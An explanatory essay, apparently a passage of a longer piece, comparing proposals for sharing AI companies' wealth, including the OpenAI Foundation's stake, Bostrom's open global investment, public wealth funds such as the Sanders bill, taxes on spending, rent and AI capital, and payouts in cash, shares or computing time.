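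Suppose investors had put in $10 billion, with returns capped at 100 times that amount, or $1 trillion. If OpenAI eventually paid out $500 billion, the nonprofit would get nothing under the cap but $130 billion from a 26% stake. If OpenAI paid out $10 trillion, the nonprofit would get $9 trillion under the cap but only $2.6 trillion from the stake. Replacing the cap with the stake therefore helps the nonprofit if OpenAI is moderately successful, but leaves it with much less if OpenAI captures a large part of the world's income.

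At the end of 2025, OpenAI's nonprofit foundation held $140.2 billion in shares and rights to another $26.8 billion, which made it the largest charity in the United States. These figures come from a tax filing obtained by the New York Times and quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). The 26% figure for the foundation's stake dates from October 2025 and excludes those rights. Any new shares OpenAI has sold to investors since then would have reduced that percentage.

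Nearly all of this wealth is on paper. The OpenAI Foundation gave away $41 million in 2025, less than 0.03% of its assets. It has since approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026). American law requires private foundations to spend about 5% of their assets each year. The OpenAI Foundation doesn't count as private, but at that rate it would have to spend over $8 billion a year.

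The OpenAI Foundation has said it will start by spending $25 billion on curing diseases and on protection against AI's dangers. A new cure could help people anywhere, but nobody has a right to any of the money. Orson Aguilar, who leads a coalition of nonprofits that monitors OpenAI, asked in The Chronicle of Philanthropy whether the foundation was a true one or "just a drawer on Sam Altman's desk".

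### Letting everyone buy shares

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) suggests that one or more companies should develop AGI and sell shares to people and governments worldwide. A single country might be allowed to own up to 20%. Each company's home government would regulate it but promise not to seize it or tax it punitively. Shareholders everywhere would then have a reason to defend the company's property rights. Rival countries could share in its profits, which might make them slightly less desperate to build AGI first.

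Shareholders would also get votes, though not necessarily equal ones. In Bostrom's illustration, a share carries 1, 10 or 1,000 votes. Anyone could buy one-vote shares. The other two kinds might be reserved for citizens of countries that accept common rules for responsible AI, with the 1,000-vote shares perhaps going to founders. Many people could then share the profits while a few kept control, as at Meta, though Bostrom would like to spread both.

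People with no savings would own no shares. The richest 1% have almost half of the world's wealth, and Bostrom estimates that share ownership has a Gini coefficient of 0.90–0.92. He argues that nationalisation would be even more unequal. If the United States took over AGI and gave every American an equal stake, the coefficient would be 0.96, because 95.8% of the world's people would have no stake. The comparison with nationalisation is reasonable, but an equal payment to everyone on Earth would have a coefficient of 0. Bostrom hopes that governments, charities and religious organisations would buy shares for people who can't afford them.

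New shareholders might gain less than they hope. If investors already expect a company to build AGI, its share price includes much of the expected profit. Someone who buys at that price gets a windfall only if the company does better than expected, while the founders and early investors keep what they have already gained.

Bostrom considers whether even a tiny share could be enough. If AI gave people access to the rest of the universe, someone who owned 1,000 galaxies could give everyone alive ten solar systems by donating 0.1% of them. He doesn't rely on this, partly because people may become less generous after such a change and partly because many care about having more than others.

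### Public wealth funds

A government could own shares on behalf of its citizens, including those who can't afford to buy any. The idea spread quickly in American politics in 2026. In June, President Trump was looking into government stakes in AI companies, according to *'It would make 'em rich'* (Hale, 2026). Sam Altman suggested that the leading companies each give 5% of their shares to a national fund, according to *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026).

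Senator Bernie Sanders went much further, with a bill that would force certain AI companies to hand over half of their shares to a fund. Prokerala's *US bill seeks 50 pc stake in AI companies* (2026) describes an analysis of the bill by the Congressional Research Service. A seven-member commission would run the fund and pay the public as the shares rose in value. The government would also get votes and seats on the companies' boards. The companies could challenge the transfer as unconstitutional. Stanciuc's *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms* (2026) reports a survey in which most people supported a transfer of this size. In late August the bill had not become law, and nobody had published details of Trump's talks with the companies.

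According to *Silicon Valley Socialism* (Cameron, 2026), Sanders expects the fund to hold $7 trillion. That is about $20,600 for each American. If the fund paid out 4% a year, each American would get about $820. At the same payout rate, Altman's 5% would pay each American about $80. If the Sanders fund's annual payout were split equally among everyone in the world, each person would get $34. These payments would grow if AI made the companies much more valuable.

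The American government already taxes company profits at 21%. A 5% stake would add a claim to 5% of the remaining 79%, or about 4% of profits, so Altman's proposal is small compared with the tax companies are supposed to pay. But a stake is harder to avoid, because a shareholder still owns part of any profits that a company moves abroad to cut its tax bill.

In *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, Wilkins and Tucker (2026) argue that public ownership brings civic benefits as well as money. But public ownership could also give the government a conflict of interest. If voters' yearly payments depended on an AI company's profits, politicians would have a reason to let the company charge high prices and keep competitors out. In *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, Zuckerman (2026) suspects that AI companies may want the state as a shareholder partly to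 protect themselves from regulation and Chinese competition.

### Taxes on spending, profits and compute

Governments rely heavily on taxing wages, which would bring in little if AI did most of the work. *Public finance in the age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) proposes mainly taxing spending instead. A 25% tax on spending works like a 20% tax on both wages and existing fortunes, so rich owners pay it whenever they spend. The tax could cover the AI tokens and robot services that people buy for themselves. Korinek and Lockwood would exempt tokens that businesses buy, because taxing those would make production more expensive. For the same reason, they would mostly avoid taxing compute until AI dominated the economy.

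A government could tax economic rent, which is income above what it takes to keep a resource in use. Suppose a company spends $100 billion on data centres. Its investors would have accepted $10 billion a year, but it makes $60 billion a year because nobody else has AGI. The government could take almost all of the extra $50 billion, and the data centres would still have been worth building.

An ordinary profit tax can stop useful investment. If investors need at least $10 billion a year from a $100 billion project that would make $12 billion, a 40% tax on the whole profit would leave them $7.2 billion, and nobody would build it. A 40% tax on only the rent, the $2 billion above what investors need, would leave $11.2 billion, so the project would go ahead.

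In practice, it is hard to tell which profits are rent. If five companies each spent $100 billion trying to build AGI and only one succeeded, its $60 billion profit would average $12 billion across the five. A tax that took $50 billion of that profit would have discouraged all five from trying.

Taxes on spending would also fail if the owners of AI spent little. Korinek and Lockwood consider an economy in which AI companies reinvest most of their income and their few owners already have everything they want. The government would then have to tax the AI capital itself, which Korinek and Lockwood compare to harvesting a growing tree. In their simplest model, the best yearly tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, which economists often put at about 4%.

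Suppose $100 trillion of AI capital grows to $120 trillion in a year. A 4% tax on the total would raise $4.8 trillion, and a 15% tax would raise $18 trillion. But the capital would then grow by about 15% a year under the lower tax and only 2% under the higher one. After eleven years, the lower tax would bring in more each year. The best rate depends on how willing people are to wait, and rises to about 11% if they are less willing than the simplest model assumes.

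### Cash, shares or computing time

A government could distribute the money from a tax or fund to people as cash. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. In 2016 the governor cancelled about half of that year's dividend, and the state's supreme court ruled that he had the power to do so. A person who lives mainly on such a payment would be in a weak position to oppose whoever sets the amount.

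Everyone could get shares in AI companies instead, an idea Korinek and Lockwood call Universal Basic Capital. Russia tried something similar in 1992, when it gave its citizens vouchers that they could exchange for shares in state companies. Many people needed money and sold their vouchers cheaply, and a few investors gained control of valuable companies. A rule against selling the shares would prevent this, but then people couldn't sell them in an emergency.

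Altman suggested in 2024 that people might receive computing time, which they could use, sell or donate. Suppose each person's share is worth $100 a year. If compute becomes scarce and its price triples, the share is worth $300, while $100 in cash buys only a third as much AI as before. If the price falls by 90%, the share is worth only $10, and the cash would have been better. Computing time would help people use AI agents to bargain or start a business, but the company that ran the chips could still decide what the AI refused to do.

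### Who could make the company pay?

The table applies the same four tests to each proposal.

| Proposal | Who can compel payment? | Does it reach countries with no AI company? | Do people get a say? | Must it come before the wealth? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall Clause | Courts | Yes, if the contract says so | Only if they help choose who spends the money | Yes |
| OpenAI Foundation's stake | The foundation, which controls the company | If the foundation chooses | No | Yes, and it already exists |
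| Open global investment | Shareholders, through the courts | Yes, for those who can buy shares | Yes, for those with voting shares | Yes, to get most of the gains |
| Public wealth fund | The company's home government | Only if that government shares | Indirectly, through elections | No, but it gets harder later |
| Taxes | Governments | Partly | Indirectly, through elections | No, if the state can still collect them |
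| Cash payments | Whoever can tax the company or owns its shares | Only if the payer includes them | No | No, but the source of money may have to |
| Computing time | The government where the chips are | Only by agreement | No, but they can use AI | No, but scarce chips may already be sold |

All of these arrangements depend on courts or governments that the company can't ignore. If its leaders gained power over the state, a contract or a tax law would have little force. Even the OpenAI Foundation's control is a legal right that a judge might have to enforce. Bostrom mentions a stronger form of pressure, intended to help other countries protect their investment from the American government. The company would put data centres in several countries, and a group of governments could switch off important chips if enough of them agreed. The same arrangement could help them collect money from the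 company. The off switch would have to be built into the chips in advance, and the company would have a strong incentive to look for a way around it.

People in countries with no AI company have the least power to demand payment. O'Keefe and colleagues see the ability to benefit these people as a main advantage of their clause over most taxes, which largely benefit the citizens of the country that collects them. A poor country could still tax its own people's spending on foreign AI, but they would bear at least part of the tax. It could also tax the foreign company's local sales if it were willing to anger that company's government. Canada planned a tax of this kind on large technology companies but dropped it in June 2025, the day before the first payments were due, because Trump had broken off trade talks over it. A small country that depended on American AI would find it even harder to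 keep such a tax under that pressure.

Few of the proposals would let ordinary people influence what the company does. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that the public could elect some of the people who distribute the windfall, which would give voters a say over the money but not over the AI. The Sanders bill would give the government votes in the companies, and whoever was in power would control those votes. Receiving $1,000 a year from any of these schemes would not give a person more control over how the company trained its models.

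### Would ordinary taxes and cheap AI be enough?

Many countries may need fewer new policies and institutions than these proposals call for. Korinek and Lockwood think existing tax systems are fairly well prepared in some ways, because many countries already tax spending and could adapt their taxes on company profits. Cameron says there is "no need to reinvent the wheel" and argues that AI companies are a poor fit for the kind of fund that Norway and Alaska built from oil. If companies keep competing, customers will also get much of the benefit through low prices, without owning shares.

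Some historical evidence supports waiting. *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood* (Weinzierl, 2025) points out that governments created the welfare state, modern income tax and value added tax in response to large economic changes, sometimes belatedly. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that taxing a windfall might be better overall than relying on a private promise. They argue for the clause partly because a few companies could agree to it now, while major tax reform needs a political majority.

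Cheap AI wouldn't be enough for someone who had lost their income. A free AI doctor and lawyer would save a family money, but the family would still have to pay for food and housing, and a data centre developer might outbid them for the land. The low prices also depend on competition, which would be gone if one company had the only AGI.

Taxes could replace the lost income, but only while the state remained accountable to its citizens. The governments in Weinzierl's examples needed their people's work and taxes, but a government funded by one AI company's taxes might not. *Democratising AI* (2023) also mentions the concern that taxes might not be enough to deal with a monopolist's windfall.

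A legislature could reduce this danger by passing a tax now on profits above 1% of world output. No company would owe anything today, so companies would have less reason to fight the tax now than they will once such profits are close. A company that later wanted to avoid the tax would have to persuade the legislature to repeal it while millions of people were expecting the money.
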